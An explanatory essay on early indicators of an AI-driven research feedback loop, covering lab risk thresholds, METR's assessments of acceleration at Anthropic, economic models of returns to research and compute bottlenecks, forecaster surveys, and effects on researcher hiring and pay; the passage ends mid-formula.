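# Early indicators of an AI research feedback loop

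## What the feedback loop is and what would count as direct evidence

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do tasks in developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading AI companies all do this, and their researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. Automation could create a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the extreme case in 1964, writing that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists, safety researchers and the companies are now trying to measure whether a weaker version has begun.

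### The stages of AI research

AI research is a cycle in which researchers choose an idea, design and run an experiment to test it, and analyse the result, which suggests the next idea. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides most of this work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data.

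A better model can help at every stage. In choosing ideas, it can judge which are promising and which are hopeless, which saves the large amount of compute that a big experiment on a hopeless idea would use. In design, it might find a smaller experiment that answers the same question, so the same amount of compute can answer more questions.

In mid-2025, AI helped most with running experiments, because much of that work is programming. One machine learning researcher told Toner and colleagues that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. This is the most literal form of the feedback loop, with one model producing training material for the next. For analysis, companies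 use models on a massive scale to grade other models' outputs and filter training data, so a better grader improves the next model's training.

The feedback can also involve all the stages at once. If AI helps find an algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is "improving itself" may mean that AI does much of the research, that it makes research faster, or that the acceleration sustains itself. Each of these can be true without the next, as a hypothetical example shows.

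Suppose a lab has enough compute for ten large experiments a month, four of which usually fail because of bugs, and it hands all its programming to AI. If the AI makes as many mistakes as the staff did, the lab still gets six usable results a month, so research is no faster even though AI now does much of it. If a better model then catches every bug, the lab gets ten usable results, and AI has made research two-thirds faster. Research then stops accelerating, because no bugs remain to catch and compute still allows only ten experiments. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the extra results would have to lead to a model that raised the pace again, perhaps by choosing better experiments, and that model would have to lead to a successor that raised it further, all without more chips or staff. Whether this can continue depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how tightly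 compute limits the work, and economists have expressed these requirements as formal conditions.

The example also shows the difference between two measures that are often treated as the same. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher achieves with AI than without it. The overall research speedup is how many times faster the company's AI progress is because of AI. A programmer in the imaginary lab might produce code ten times faster without speeding up the lab's overall progress at all.

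The usual technical term, recursive self-improvement, is too ambiguous to help much here. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that needs no people. In a paper with seven other economists, the two researchers stopped using it as a technical term and instead asked whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

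### Thresholds for direct evidence

Direct evidence of the loop would be a sustained rise in the pace of AI progress that researchers can attribute to AI doing the research. Six months of fast progress due to luck would not qualify, nor would a speedup that came from more chips or staff. The share of code that AI writes would not qualify either, because it doesn't measure the pace of progress.

Companies and researchers have tried to define the feedback loop in terms they can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is a set of models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic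 must observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. This version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

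Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of it into one, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain in algorithms' efficiency) grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic clarified the distinction in April 2026 because readers could take its earlier phrase about compressing two years of progress into one to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

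In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors, such as slower growth in compute, offset the gain and kept the overall pace flat. Its reasoning was that a flat trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration later. The threshold therefore requires more than AI speeding up research, and comes close to requiring that the acceleration sustain itself. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

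Tom Davidson had proposed a simpler test a year earlier in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note for discussion. He sets compute aside and looks only at software, meaning algorithms, data and techniques for getting more out of a trained model. His threshold for danger is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every twelve months, it would then halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year.

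Davidson wanted companies to act before that point. His warning sign is software progress at twice the usual pace, with three years' worth in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long window guards against flukes, but he would accept one year's worth in six months if AI were very probably the cause. This measure fails if the pace jumps from below double to above triple between two readings, so he added a test of ability. If a model cannot do, say, five out of ten AI research tasks on its own, a company can argue that the model will not suddenly and greatly speed up its research.

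Anthropic's doubling of overall progress and Davidson's tripling of software progress are closer than they look. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three a year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress, a factor of 81, in one year. If compute still grows by a factor of three, algorithms must improve by a factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. On those figures, a company that doubled its overall pace through software alone would be at Davidson's danger line rather than his warning sign.

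The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a higher bar. Its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lower "High" threshold required help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

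Anthropic has since concluded that it met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing of 10 November 2026 that announced this. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. Anthropic has not published its forecast, so outsiders cannot check it.

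METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A small team spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. More tentatively, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, this means the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI's extra help, so AI sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7 rather than 2.

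These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, concluded from the later assessment that the company had by then crossed it. The evidence that research has sped up is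 fairly good, but it is less clear whether it has sped up by the required factor.

### Leading and lagging indicators, and the likelihood ratio

Even good direct evidence comes late, because a new model's test scores reflect research that finished some time before, and it takes several models to tell a new trend from noise. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner found that Anthropic amended the warning a week later to add that this had happened to it before.

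The pace of progress is therefore a poor early warning, and so is any lagging indicator, a measurement that changes only after the pace does. Toner and colleagues count tests of AI's research abilities as possible leading indicators, which change before the pace does, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. They expect records from inside companies to lag, and hiring to lag especially far behind, because a company could sideline its human researchers well before it changed whom it hired or dismissed.

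Being early is not enough, however, if the signal would have appeared anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable an observation is if the loop is running than if it is not, and it says how far the observation should move one's opinion:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the odds that the loop is running are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A company then reports that AI writes most of its code. Suppose this report is 95% likely if the loop is running and 80% likely if AI is merely a good programming tool. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, about 1.2, so the probability rises only to 23%. Suppose instead that the pace of progress doubles with no matching rise in compute or staff, and that this is 50% likely with the loop and 5% likely without it. The ratio is 10, so the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

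The absence of a signal is also evidence, and it can be stronger or weaker evidence than the signal's presence. With the same numbers, learning that AI does *not* write most of the company's code would cut the probability from 20% to about 6%, since a running loop would almost certainly involve AI-written code. An indicator can therefore be nearly useless for confirming the loop but still good for ruling it out. When several indicators point the same way, we can multiply their ratios together only if the indicators are independent of each other both when the loop is running and when it isn't. Three measures that all rise because one company bought more chips are closer to a single observation.

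### Why experts read the same evidence in opposite ways

Agreeing on the likelihood of each outcome is the hard part. *When AI Builds AI* is based on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The groups kept talking past each other, which the organisers attributed to different ideas about how automation proceeds.

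In the explosive scenario, AI's boost to research productivity starts at perhaps 20% and grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, because faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but each round of research yields too little to power the next. In a third scenario, the parts of the process that haven't been sped up limit the whole, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. If a tenth of the work must still go at human speed, the whole can never run more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Alternatively, the work itself may expand, as progress keeps creating a need for new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

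AI could take over more tasks and research could speed up for a while whether the feedback loop leads to an explosion or fizzles. A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI is accelerating research, but it may be about as likely before a fizzle as before an explosion.

Each camp could also explain evidence that seemed to favour the other. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that engineers would soon replace. When AI automated a growing share of research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw momentum, while sceptics replied that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress through them only brought the next obstacle closer. Neither interpretation is unreasonable, which is why Toner and colleagues concluded that new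 data might not settle the dispute, and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out.

METR's later work only partly eases this problem. According to Lorica, its team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding has some value, but the researchers cannot tell whether there is no bottleneck or whether one exists and has not yet begun to slow progress.

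Secrecy makes detection harder still. Companies use their best models internally before release, and their disclosures about their own research are patchy and mostly voluntary, so research could accelerate greatly with few outward signs. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest timing AI's progress through four levels of research work, from engineering to conducting experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally setting a research programme's direction. The time between the earlier levels may give some indication of when AI will reach the last. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two levels, and they expected that little evidence of progress there might appear until shortly before full automation.

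## What the loop would do to jobs, investment and output

Economists model the feedback loop with equations they already use for research in general. The equations show how a loop that accelerates differs from one that dies out, and economists can use them to predict changes in staff, spending and output. Many of these changes could be either increases or decreases, which limits what hiring figures or national statistics can reveal about the loop.

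### The basic model

The simplest model tracks software efficiency, A, which is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Its growth rate, g, is

g = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

where ^ means "to the power of". E is research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra input helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and the constant δ (delta) covers everything else. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, the default values are about 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. On those values, doubling the research input makes software improve 32% faster, while doubling efficiency makes further improvement 20% slower.

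If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input, E, rises in proportion to A. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the two exponents then combine, and growth varies as A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. A feedback loop alone therefore doesn't guarantee that growth will speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered better tools for designing chips.

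Early data would barely distinguish a lab where efficiency growth is speeding up from one where it is slowing down. Suppose λ − β is +0.1 in one lab and −0.1 in another. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate is 10^0.1, or 1.26, times its starting value in the first lab and 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, times in the second. If efficiency in both labs starts out growing fast enough to triple in a year, then after twelve months it has risen 3.2-fold in the first lab and 2.8-fold in the second. The first lab completes its tenfold gain after about 22 months and the second after about 28.

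Nobody can measure software efficiency precisely enough to tell these histories apart with confidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown in the leading models, and they range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year.

On the same assumptions, efficiency in the first lab would become infinite after about nine years, while growth in the second would keep slowing. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since some limit would stop growth first. He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation, because with slightly weaker feedback, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any fixed date. He thinks people have neglected the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to produce the next. If that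 time cannot fall below, say, three months, progress cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is. But the model covers only cheaper AI labour, not smarter AI, so it may understate what the loop could do.

### Measuring the loop's strength

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the condition as a ratio. This ratio, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the basic model it equals λ ÷ β, so the loop accelerates if it exceeds 1.

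Their example is a lab in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The lab starts with one researcher, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months.

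Software could improve quickly even if the feedback loop fizzled. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that the best AI systems were already improving at about this pace in early 2025, but that pace included gains from better chips and higher spending, whereas the 30-fold improvement would come from software alone.

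*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the history of several kinds of software to estimate the returns to research. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.825, a little below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. The 90% ranges are 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Of the reported ranges, only the one for programs that solve logic problems, 1.3 to 6.9, is entirely above 1.

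Estimates for modern AI are also uncertain. Eth and Davidson guessed that the returns were between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. In a later Forethought study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expected full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

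Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, when people still do much of the research. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. If a 1% gain comes back as more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. The condition is

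return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is λ ÷ β. In the basic model, research input rises in proportion to efficiency, so the other two terms multiply to 1, but in a real lab their product may not be 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research input. Efficiency and input have each roughly tripled every year, so the first term is about 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and find that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The middle term must then exceed 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had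 to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% a point, compounded, so the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

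But their conclusion depends heavily on the first term. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. Erdil and his co-authors warn that dividing growth rates in this way can give a result that differs from a more careful estimate by a factor of three or more. The 9% is also an average over a period when the response was probably rising, so the latest models may add more per point.

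*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) analyzes where continued automation would lead. It separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

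His central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, and the software loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations. That share depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, rising from 0% in the slowest fifth of simulations to 85% in the fastest fifth. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could therefore become strong enough later, and better measurements of software efficiency would be the most useful data for telling whether it will.

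### Why the loop could cross the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a reproduction number for AI research, which works much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI would raise later research productivity if none of the boost were lost. The fraction of the boost that remains after review, testing, training and deployment is χ (chi), and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. In the basic model, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so the reproduction number is again λ ÷ β. A small gain leads to larger gains in later generations of AI if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

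The reproduction number can rise above 1 without a visible jump in the pace of progress. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of AI's work survives the process, and then falls below 1 again as ideas get harder to find. His equations imply that the pace rises by only 1% or 2% while the number is above 1. Without AI's help, the pace would have halved by then, so the loop's main effect is to prevent a slowdown. Progress would look steady, yet AI would reach human-level generality after 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, but they show why steady progress doesn't rule out a loop.

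Progress can also be fast while the reproduction number is below 1. More chips and staff speed up research without necessarily changing the number, because the gains and the growing difficulty both arrive sooner. When the number is above 1, the time a new model takes to improve research limits how fast the gains compound. If that time is six months and the number is 2, a gain takes at least six months to double, however much research the lab does.

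In Burtsev's extension to several labs, the loop can sustain itself across the industry if labs copy each other's improvements, even when every lab's own reproduction number is below 1. Records from a single company could then miss the loop.

### Compute as a second input

The models above mostly treat research input as a single quantity, but researchers also need compute for experiments. A lab with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might only accumulate ideas it can't test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, careful thinking can largely replace experiments, while below 1 the scarce input limits how much research gets done.

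Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight, and AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. In the standard formula, research effort rises about 330-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but slightly less than doubles if it is 0.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the loop once AI can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share must exceed β. With *GATE*'s values and a labour share of 60%, that product is 0.24 and β is 0.32, so the loop doesn't explode. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human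 researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff during this period. If companies respond by greatly increasing their compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The first specification gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

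Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Some ideas need testing on models nearly as large as the best ones, and the best models kept growing. So although each unit of compute got cheaper, a near-frontier experiment got more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without such experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

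The results diverge because falling compute prices make experiments cheaper, while growing models make them more expensive. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the largest models to the analysis should not have changed the result, yet the result changed completely.

The second specification relies on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments a company could run, which is the input this specification is about, never varies in their data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments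 and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. They call the earlier findings inconclusive.

Practical experience doesn't settle the matter either. In favour of substitution, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But past researchers may have found so many improvements because each increase in compute let them try things nobody could have tried before, and with fixed hardware they would run out of new things to try. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out this bottleneck, so it is probably too high if experiments are hard to replace.

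Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more at little expense by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely speed up progress, but doubling both would speed it up a great deal, compute is the bottleneck.

### Predictions for jobs, spending and output

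The models' predictions differ between partial automation, in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest, and near-full automation, in which people do only a few. Self-sustaining acceleration does not have to come after both. In Tadepalli's model, it can begin while people still do some of the work, and near-full automation could happen without ever producing it.

The loop could either increase or reduce the number of research jobs. Suppose AI halves the staff a project needs. A company that triples its number of projects then needs 50% more staff, while one that increases it by half needs 25% fewer. Researchers' pay could also rise or fall, because work that AI cannot do may become more valuable while other work loses value. Even self-sustaining acceleration would not settle what happens to jobs or pay, because companies might keep hiring people they no longer need if regulation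 requires it or new methods spread slowly.

Spending on compute is easier to predict. Automating AI research creates a new use for chips, because the systems doing the research run on them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Self-sustaining acceleration would also raise the return on each extra chip, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to attract more investment. But investors already finance most of the companies' spending because of what they expect AI to earn, so greater optimism would raise spending even without the loop.

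Algorithmic progress should be faster than it would have been without AI, but not necessarily faster than last year, since ideas also get harder to find. It could also speed up for a while and then stall. If AI is good at improving only one part of the training process, the other parts will eventually limit overall progress. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

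The effect on national output depends on whether the gains in AI research carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become very good at tasks whose answers computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but remain mediocre at running a hospital. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate without much change in output.

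If AI raises output across much of the economy, the extra income could pay for more chips and data, which would make AI more capable and raise output again. This could sustain an acceleration even when better algorithms alone could not, although building data centres takes longer than changing software. A single company can do the same by reinvesting its revenue, without waiting for the national economy to grow.

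Employment in the wider economy is even harder to predict. Under narrow acceleration it might hardly change. Under broad acceleration AI could replace workers, but a richer economy could also create more demand for them. If an industry changes quickly, workers also have less time to move to other jobs.

The table compares each outcome with what would happen if AI did no AI research. "Ambiguous" marks every prediction that could go either way.

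| Indicator | Partial automation | Near-full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Ambiguous: fewer people per project, but more projects | Ambiguous: down unless the remaining human tasks limit progress | Ambiguous: progress no longer needs more staff, but companies may still hire |
| Researcher pay | Ambiguous: up where AI cannot do the work, down where it can | Ambiguous: very high for a few people, or down for nearly all | Ambiguous: depends on whether any human work remains essential |
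| Compute spending | Up | Up, and a larger share of research budgets | Up, although the acceleration does not depend on it |
| Wider employment | Ambiguous, and probably little changed | Ambiguous: depends on whether AI can also do other jobs | Ambiguous: AI may replace workers, or growth may create demand for them |
| Algorithmic progress | Up, but ambiguous relative to its own past trend | Up sharply at first, then ambiguous: it may accelerate or fizzle | Up, and still speeding up |
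| National output | Up slightly | Ambiguous: up if the gains are broad, little changed if they are narrow | Ambiguous: a surge if the gains are broad, little changed if they are narrow |

Only compute spending and algorithmic progress would move in a clear direction in most cases, and employment would not in any of them. A fall in research jobs could mean AI has taken over the work or investors have lost interest, while a rise could mean people have become the bottleneck or the company has raised more money. Financial markets might react before any of these indicators change, since expectations of fast growth should in theory raise long-term interest rates.

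### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts made in late 2025 by a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to remain only about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in both 2019 and 2023. Some participants attributed the low figure to AI and others to the wider economy.

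The median expert also expected the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise by about 40%, from $14.2 million to $20 million. These forecasts imply strong but fairly ordinary growth, with no explosion before 2030. But the panel had a poor record of forecasting AI progress itself. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% on one set of the problems shortly after the survey closed.

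A smaller survey had asked about acceleration directly. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study run with the same institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take four months.

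METR defined the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times as much compute developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. A single test is rarely useful for comparing models with very different abilities, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally valuable.

Tripling the overall pace of progress is a high threshold. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three a year, so tripling the pace with no change in the growth of compute would require five years of algorithmic progress in one. More investment in chips could also help to triple the pace, so reaching the threshold would not by itself prove that AI was the cause.

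The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that the most likely source of a speedup was techniques for improving a model after its initial training. METR then asked how the probability would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Taken at face value, the medians imply that AI outperforming people on such projects would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1 for the experts.

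Many participants expected AI to beat people on day-long research tasks by 2027, so neither group would have learned much if it did. The experts gave more weight to whether a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. If the panel agreed, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

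These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants' explanations are more useful. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level generality, and expected energy use to change enormously as a result. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the extreme outcomes.

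## Hiring and pay at AI companies

Hiring is an unreliable sign of the feedback loop, although outsiders can find staff numbers more easily than internal research records. A company should need fewer researchers if AI does its research, but it can automate much of that work and still hire. Its researcher numbers can also fall for reasons other than automation.

### Why automation can make researchers more valuable

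*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production to jobs that machines partly take over. In Kremer's theory, every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything. He named it after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks and does each task to a quality proportional to the time spent on it. Output is all the qualities multiplied together. The company can hand any task to a machine that does it at a fixed quality, θ (theta), and the worker then spreads the same hours over the tasks that remain. Once the company has automated k tasks,

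output = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

where a is the worker's productivity.

Suppose a researcher has four equally long tasks: choosing an idea, designing the experiment, writing the code and analysing the result. Output is the product of the quality of each task, and each quality starts at 1, so output is also 1. AI then takes over the code and the analysis, but does them only 60% as well. The researcher now has twice as long for the idea and the design, so the quality of each rises to 2. Output rises 44%, to 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44, even though the AI is worse at its tasks than the researcher was.

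If the AI improves from 60% to 90% of the researcher's original quality, output rises to 3.24. The researcher does the same work as before, but it now contributes to more than twice as much output. Employers who compete for that work will pay more for it, so pay can rise as automation advances.

Each further task is harder to automate in a way that raises output, because the researcher does the remaining tasks better as their number falls. With AI at 60% of the researcher's original quality, handing over the design as well would cut output to 0.86. Automating the design raises output only once AI does it better than the researcher originally did. For the last task, AI would have to do four times as well as the researcher originally did, because the researcher now spends all day on it.

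The company might automate the last task sooner than that, because it saves the whole salary only once that task is automated. In the aleximas essay's example, a company can automate one task for $10 million, an investment that is far more attractive if it eliminates a job than if 19 other tasks still need a person. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that such jobs would disappear abruptly, after a period in which the people doing them became increasingly valuable. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can jump even when AI improves smoothly. Headcount could therefore grow until shortly before it fell sharply.

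A Stanford working paper, *Workflows and Automation*, describes another reason for a late jump. People get better at one task by doing related ones, so a researcher who stopped coding might become worse at designing experiments. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group has little or no effect on output, but automating the rest has a larger effect.

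The O-ring model probably exaggerates how much researchers gain from extra time, because it assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. In the example with AI at 60%, output rises only if doubling the time improves each remaining task by at least two-thirds. An extra month spent choosing an experiment may not improve the choice that much.

### How the same automation can raise or cut headcount

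A company that gets more from each researcher may want more researchers or fewer. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A piece of research then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its previous time, so output per researcher rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82. If labour is the only cost, research becomes 45% cheaper.

The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand for research, which is roughly the percentage by which the amount a company wants rises when the price falls by 1%. Headcount changes by a factor of

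1.82^(elasticity − 1)

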